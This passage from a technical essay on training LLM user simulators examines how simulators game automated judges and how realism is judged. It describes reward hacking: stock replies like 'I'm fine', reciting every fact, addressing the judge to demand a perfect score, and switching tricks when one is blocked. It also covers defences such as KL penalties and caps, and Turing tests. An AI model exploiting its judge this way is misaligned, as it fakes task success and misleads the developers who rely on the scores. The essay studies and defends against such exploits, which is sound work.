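The UserLLM benchmark has a similar weakness. It includes Naous and colleagues' test of whether the simulator stays in the user's role, which gives full marks to any message that mentions none of the multiple-choice answers, so "I'm fine" would pass. Other parts of the benchmark measure things like the variety of opening messages, which makes it harder to do well overall with stock phrases.

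Zhou and colleagues replaced error counting in both tasks with scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. For Humanual, they also rewarded replies for matching the length of the real reply and for sharing words with it. The simulator stopped collapsing into stock phrases, and its reply lengths became much more realistic.

### Opposite rewards, opposite failures

Simulators learn to write shorter replies when the judge counts mistakes and longer ones when it counts covered content. Suppose the chatbot asks what is wrong with the kettle, and the real customer writes "lid wont shut and it leaks". The replies and scores below are invented. The coverage score is the share of the customer's two facts that the reply contains. The mistake score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 for each claim the customer didn't make.

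| Simulated reply | Facts covered | Unsupported claims | Coverage score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leaks from the spout" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| "The lid won't shut, it leaks, it's noisy, it's slow to boil and the light is broken." | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "its not great" | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The first reply is the most plausible answer to the question, but the long list scores highest on coverage, and the empty phrase scores highest when mistakes are counted against a reply.

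Combining the two scores can help. Subtracting $w$ points for each unsupported claim gives the plausible reply $0.5 - w$, the long list $1 - 3w$ and the empty phrase 0. The plausible reply scores highest only when $w$ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below that range the long list wins, and above it the empty phrase does. A developer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error, and it may differ between situations. Even with the right weight, the judge is still fixed, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the simulator does best by giving the winning reply every time.

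*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) also warns that coverage is easy to exploit. A simulator with a detailed list of things to ask for can get full marks by reciting the list. The paper's remedy is to give the simulator only a vague description of the task while the judge scores its messages against the detailed one. The simulator can no longer copy the details, but it may miss some because it lacks information.

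### Does written criticism remove the incentive?

Sun and colleagues trained a simulator called DITTO on written criticism as well as scores, because a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether a response was too polite, too predictable or flawed in some other way. The model writes a draft, and a judge scores it and explains what was wrong. The same model then writes a new version with the criticism in its prompt, which the judge also scores. Eight drafts per prompt produce 16 versions, and GRPO shifts probability towards those that score above the group's average. A further training term compares only the rewritten versions with one another. After training, DITTO generates responses without criticism in its prompt.

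The table compares DITTO with the same model trained on scores alone.

| Task | Scoring | Before training | Scores only | Scores and criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (what others believe) | Answer key | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.930 |
| LifeChoices (a character's decisions) | Answer key | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.800 |
| TwinVoice (which reply fits a person) | Answer key | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 |
| Sotopia | Judge | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 |
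| MirrorBench | Judge and vocabulary statistics | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 |
| CoSER | Judge | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 |
| Average of all ten tasks | | 0.533 | 0.678 | 0.726 |

Sun and colleagues tested each task on only 100 cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The three largest gains from criticism over scores alone were on tasks with an answer key, although they conclude that criticism helps most on subjective tasks. Those gains are also the most trustworthy, because a model can't exploit an answer key as it can an automated judge.

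Criticism doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. It affects which versions the model writes, but the training signal for each version still depends only on how its score compares with the rest of the group's. A trick that earns a high score is therefore rewarded as much as before.

Criticism could even make tricks easier to find. In one Sotopia example, the feedback includes the line "relationship scoring here rewards warmth, trust, and clarity" and describes what a conversation would need for a top mark. Such advice raises the share of replies that follow a rewarded pattern, whether the pattern is good behaviour or a trick. Much of the advice is also about closing the sale. Real sellers often fail to do that, so a simulator that follows the advice may become a better negotiator than the people it is supposed to imitate.

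Still, criticism can influence which of several high-scoring habits a model picks up. With scores alone, the model got worse at keeping its character's secrets over training, but with criticism it kept them better. Keeping secrets had little effect on the overall score, but a rewrite that followed advice about them could also score well for other reasons, and the model would then learn to keep secrets along with whatever else had raised the score. The feedback also included objections to repetitive and theatrical phrasing, which is a real fault in a simulated seller.

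OSim-8B suggests that criticism isn't enough protection. Zhou and colleagues list Sotopia among the tasks they used this kind of training for. If they used it for the expert that addressed the judge, the exploit appeared despite the criticism.

### Comparing the defences

Some developers limit how much a simulator can gain from the judge. Wang and colleagues cap their judge's rating at 5 out of 7, reasoning that a reply that seems more human than the real person's may be a sign of reward hacking. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* gives its simulator the full reward for naturalness if a discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and no reward otherwise. Both methods remove the incentive to exaggerate beyond the limit, but they don't stop a simulator from using a trick to reach it. For example, if an honest reply is rated 4 and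 a trick is rated 7, the cap lowers the trick's rating to 5, which is still higher than the honest reply's.

Detectors and rules have to deal with one trick after another. In each of four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and every time the model exploited a different one. Other patterns were available because the researchers had planted several, but Gandhi and colleagues saw the same thing happen with tricks that arose on their own.

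Developers can look for likely tricks before training. For a simulator, they could have the judge score some stock phrases, a recital of every possible fact and a claim to deserve full marks, then count how often the simulator writes anything similar. This is harder than in maths, where a program can identify the answers the judge wrongly accepted. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the first pattern was later overtaken by one that the judge accepted more often.

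A KL penalty discourages all tricks that are rare in the starting model, including those nobody has thought of. Suppose the starting model writes "I'm fine" once in 1,000 replies, and the judge scores it 0.5 points above everything else. At the exact optimum, that reply's share rises to 0.3% with $\beta = 0.5$, but to 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. The OSim-8B experts and Lyu and colleagues' models were trained without a KL penalty, so their failures don't show how well a strong one would work. But a strong penalty also limits useful changes and preserves whatever habits the starting model has. The experts started from an assistant, so a penalty would have kept them talking much like one, whereas starting from the midtrained model would have kept them closer to how people talk.

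Statistics such as reply length and vocabulary are easy to monitor and hard to sway with persuasive wording. They can also agree surprisingly well with human judgements. Sun and colleagues cite a test of CoSER in which a simple count of word sequences shared with the original dialogue matched human judgements 75.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a GPT-4o judge and 77.5% for DeepSeek-R1. However, once a statistic becomes part of the reward, it can no longer give independent warning that the simulator is exploiting the judge. Zhou and colleagues rewarded the Humanual simulator for matching the length of real replies, so its realistic lengths showed only that this part of the training had worked.

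Rewarding a simulator for matching the length of each real reply can also reduce variety. If half of customers write 4 words and half write 24, and the reward falls with the square of the difference between the simulated and real lengths, the length with the highest average reward is 14 words, which no customer writes.

Evaluating with a different judge, as Wu and colleagues did, can expose tricks that work on only one model. But any competent judge that only counts mistakes will give "I'm fine" a high score.

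Several of these defences bring imitation back into the reward. Rewards for matching length and words compare the simulator's replies with a demonstration, and a KL penalty towards a midtrained model keeps the simulator close to what it learned from people. Each added statistic corrects only the feature it measures, whereas maximum likelihood covers all the features at once and has no judge to exploit. In a test on 1,100 prompts, Zhou and colleagues' simulator had a median reply length of 18 words after midtraining alone, compared with 23 for people and 116 for a Qwen3 assistant. It used Markdown in 1.6% of replies, compared with 2.9% for people and 22.8% for the assistant.

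## How far can human judges of realism be trusted?

Replacing the automated judge with people would stop some of these exploits. Someone reading the haggling scene wouldn't rate the seller higher for announcing that the relationship score should be perfect. But people can be fooled too, and in some experiments they picked a machine as the human more often than they picked the real person.

### When people pick the machine

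These experiments are versions of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to check whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had each judge chat for five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program. Judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. They recognised real people as human only 67% of the time.

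*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study by the same researchers. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side, then decided which was human. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. The researchers told some models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, and told others to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. They then repeated the study with 205 new participants, who chatted for 15 minutes instead of five. The table shows how often judges picked the model as the human.

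| Model | 5 minutes, no persona | 5 minutes, with persona | 15 minutes, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |

Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23% of the five-minute chats and 17% of the longer ones, so they weren't simply guessing. Longer chats didn't help them identify Llama. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Llama's 56% in the first study was not significantly different from the result for real people, but GPT-4.5's 73% was significantly higher. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a Turing test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed the experiment.

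For a simulator, a win rate of 73% is a warning sign. A model that matched people exactly would win half the time, so the extra 23 percentage points show that GPT-4.5's conversations differed from people's. For a win rate $w$, the difference is at least

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(h, p_\theta) \;\geq\; \left|\, w - \tfrac{1}{2} \,\right|$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. It runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4.5 was therefore at least 0.23 away from the human participants when it had the persona, and at least 0.14 away when it didn't. These are minimum distances, so either version could be closer to people, but training on the judges' choices would favour the persona regardless.

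### The cues people use

Most judges made small talk, asking about daily activities, opinions and feelings. Dolan reports that they tended to choose the partner who made small typos, didn't know about a topic, or answered directly and informally. A model can do all of these things in every conversation, but real people do them only some of the time.

Suppose judges choose whichever partner makes a typo, and guess if both or neither do. If a share $q$ of real people and a share $s$ of the model's conversations contain a typo, the model's win rate is

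$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{s - q}{2}$$

Suppose 30% of people make a typo, and a judge comparing a person's text with a model's picks the one with a typo as human, guessing if both or neither has one. A model that makes typos as often as people do would have a win rate of 0.5, while one that always makes them would have a win rate of 0.85. Rewarding wins would therefore teach the model to make typos every time.

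*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written personal profiles for jobs, dating or renting out a home. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether it was right made little difference.

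Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas about machine text. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a text was machine-written with the features machine text had.

| Feature of the profile | Chance that people judged it machine-written | Chance that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
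| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |

People also trusted profiles that used the first person or mentioned family, although machines wrote about these things as often as people did.

The researchers then trained classifiers to predict participants' verdicts and used them to select machine-written profiles that people would probably judge human. New participants judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people and 51.6% for ordinary machine-written ones. The classifiers from the main experiments predicted individual verdicts only about 58% of the time. Even a weak predictor was therefore enough to find machine-written profiles that were judged human more often than real people's, because the researchers could pick those with the most persuasive cues. Training a simulator on a reward model of human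 realism judgements would also favour outputs with these cues.

Typos made judges slightly less likely to think a human had written a profile in these experiments, but more likely to think a chat partner was human in the later Turing tests. The settings differ, but using polished chatbots may also have changed people's idea of how a machine writes. If so, a reward model trained on old judgements will go out of date. Human judges do adapt to new machines, as a retrained discriminator would, but probably too slowly to keep up with a training run.

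### People compared with a language model judge

Language models can be better than people at telling a real person from a model. *HAL* (2026) analyses 557 side-by-side Turing tests, apparently the same ones that *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) takes from the GPT-4.5 study. The human judges identified the real person in 54.6% of them, while GPT-5, reading the finished conversations, did so in 64.8%. *HAL* turns GPT-5's explanations into a list of 32 human-like traits in order to train models to show more of them, but a simulator should show each trait only as often as people do.

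Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for simulated users. For 50 people in chats and 50 on Reddit, they compared the majority vote of about six participants with Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict. Sonnet was generally better at finding the real reply, but people and Sonnet did about equally well on the chat simulator trained with an indistinguishability reward. Across the full chat test, participants chose that simulator's replies over the real ones 57% of the time.

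The comparison favours Sonnet, because participants had to choose while Sonnet could give a neutral rating of 4, and Wang and colleagues excluded its neutral ratings. Suppose a judge recognises the real reply in 20 of 50 cases and cannot tell in the other 30. Its accuracy is 100% if only the 20 count, but about 70% if it has to guess the rest.

Wang and colleagues also warn that people found Reddit harder to judge than chats. Participants took about 73 seconds per Reddit question, over 40% longer than for chats, though Reddit questions also had more text (about 1,680 words compared with 1,300). Wang and colleagues therefore treat their human results as support for broad trends and not as conclusive evidence, especially on Reddit.

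Difficult questions are a problem for this kind of test because judges who guess make any simulator look good. Suppose careful readers would choose a simulator's replies only 20% of the time, but three quarters of participants guess. The win rate would be

$$0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.425$$

which looks fairly close to parity. Wang and colleagues excluded participants who failed questions about what they had read, and the SFT simulator's win rate of 0.41 on Reddit suggests that not everyone was guessing. Including an obviously bad simulator, as the Turing tests did with ELIZA, would show more directly how much the judges could notice.

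A language model can judge realism more accurately than people without being safer to train against. Sonnet judged replies from simulators that had never trained against it, and one that had might have learned to produce unrealistic replies that Sonnet accepts. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about their own training judge, Qwen3.5-397B. People are less accurate, but they can catch tricks that work only on language models.

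### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human judges cause mode collapse even when nobody is trying to fool them. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If judges share this typicality bias, the reward they give is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

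where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the reply, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model, which stands for how typical it is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 means that an answer whose log probability is one nat higher per token is preferred in 64% of comparisons. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since equally correct answers can differ in other ways, such as how clearly they are written.

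Putting the biased reward into the solution for penalised preference training gives

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The noise term cancels because it is the same for every reply to $x$. If all replies are equally good, training raises each probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales. Suppose the customers are terse 50% of the time, ask a follow-up question 30% of the time and are rude 20% of the time, and $\alpha = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma$ is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6 and they become 95%, 4% and 0.4%. The judge rates rude replies as highly as the others, and they almost disappear only because they are less common.

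The measured values of $\alpha$ can't go directly into this formula, because they were estimated from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a ten-token reply, the corresponding $\alpha$ would be about 0.057, which gives a $\gamma$ of only 1.1 with $\beta = 0.5$. The sharpening would be strong only with the much smaller values of $\beta$ that some developers use.

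HelpSteer's raters judged helpfulness, so the estimate doesn't measure the bias in realism judgements, which could well be stronger. If a judge knows how customers behave but not how often the simulator produces each reply, they have good reason to consider a common reply more realistic than a rare one.

Typicality bias need not cause mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that a perfectly estimated reward can carry the bias, but finds that models can also be more varied than their target, depending on the model and data. Fine-tuning on examples brought their diversity closer to the target, whether it started too low or too high.

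### Recovering the variety with a prompt

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy, which needs no training. The developer asks the model for several replies with their probabilities, rather than a single reply, and then draws one of them. The paper tested this on conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. A model played the person being persuaded and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. The researchers then compared the simulated donations with real ones from 200 conversations.

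Verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to the human spread than ordinary prompts did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on 739 of the human conversations, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to the median donation than the fine-tuned model did. The simulated people resisted and changed their minds more, as real people do, but their language was still too complex. Since the real participants had talked to human persuaders, some of the remaining differences may come from the persuader rather than the simulator.

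The prompt's success shows that assistant models retain some of the variety they learned earlier. It doesn't show that typicality bias hid that variety, since the prompt might help whatever the cause. Asking for probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the technique did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers, though it tested lists of answers rather than conversations.

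### A thousand customers who all talk alike

A judge who reads only one reply can't tell that the others are the same. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, but across separate calls they picked the same one more than 94% of the time. Each answer was acceptable on its own. Similarly, a thousand judges could each approve one of a thousand identical simulated customers. More careful judges wouldn't help, because no single reply contains evidence of the repetition. The Turing tests have the same limit, since playing one introverted young person convincingly doesn't show that a model can imitate how older or more talkative people chat.

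Judges could compare sets of replies instead. Suppose 20% of real customers are rude and a simulator never is, but otherwise matches them. A judge sees $m$ real replies and $m$ simulated ones, chooses the set with a rude reply as the real one, and guesses if there is none. The judge is right with probability

$$1 - \frac{0.8^m}{2}$$

which is 60% with one reply in each set and 95% with ten. This assumes that the judge knows to look for rudeness, but a judge with no such idea might still notice that one set is oddly uniform.

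People can recognise sameness when they see outputs together. In a separate part of *Verbalized Sampling*, annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes on the same topic scored 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. The annotators agreed well with one another about jokes and stories but less about poems. But they were judging variety, not realism, and rewarding variety alone could produce simulated customers who differ more than real ones do.

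*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) comes closer to judging the realism of a set. Participants compared human discussions among several social media users with simulated ones, and identified the human discussion 61% of the time. They did worse when Llama 3 70B wrote the simulation than when GPT-4o did. But a discussion isn't a random sample of users, because its speakers respond to one another. A model could write a lively argument between different characters and still use the same characters in every discussion.

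None of these studies trained a simulator on people's verdicts about sets of replies. That would require several real replies to the same situation, and a log usually contains only one. To work around this, a developer could recruit several people to play the same customer, or group similar situations together. The judge would also have much more to read, and one verdict on ten replies doesn't show which of them to reinforce. For traffic, Ahmadi and colleagues removed each run in turn and checked how the score changed. This method could divide the credit among replies, but it would need a reward model that can score sets, since people could hardly judge every reduced set.

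### Errors that people still catch

Human judges can still find faults that barely affect likelihood, such as a simulated driver crashing needlessly or a simulated customer giving thanks for a refund nobody has mentioned. They also resist some tricks that fool automated judges. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, for example, the annotators were not fooled by the judge-trained models' rambling replies.

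People seem to do better when asked about a specific fault. Jakesch and colleagues asked other participants whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who had written them. One rule labelled a profile machine-written if at least one in three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people asked directly who had written the profiles. Combining raters probably explains little of this gain, since a majority vote of three independent judges, each right 51.7% of the time, would be right only about 53% of the time.

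These answers can also provide a target for training a simulator. Raters found 13.6% of machine-written profiles nonsensical, compared with 9.6% of those by real people. A developer can measure the simulator's rate over many profiles and train it until the rate falls to 9.6%. A reward that penalised every nonsensical profile would push the rate towards zero, making the simulated people more coherent than real ones.
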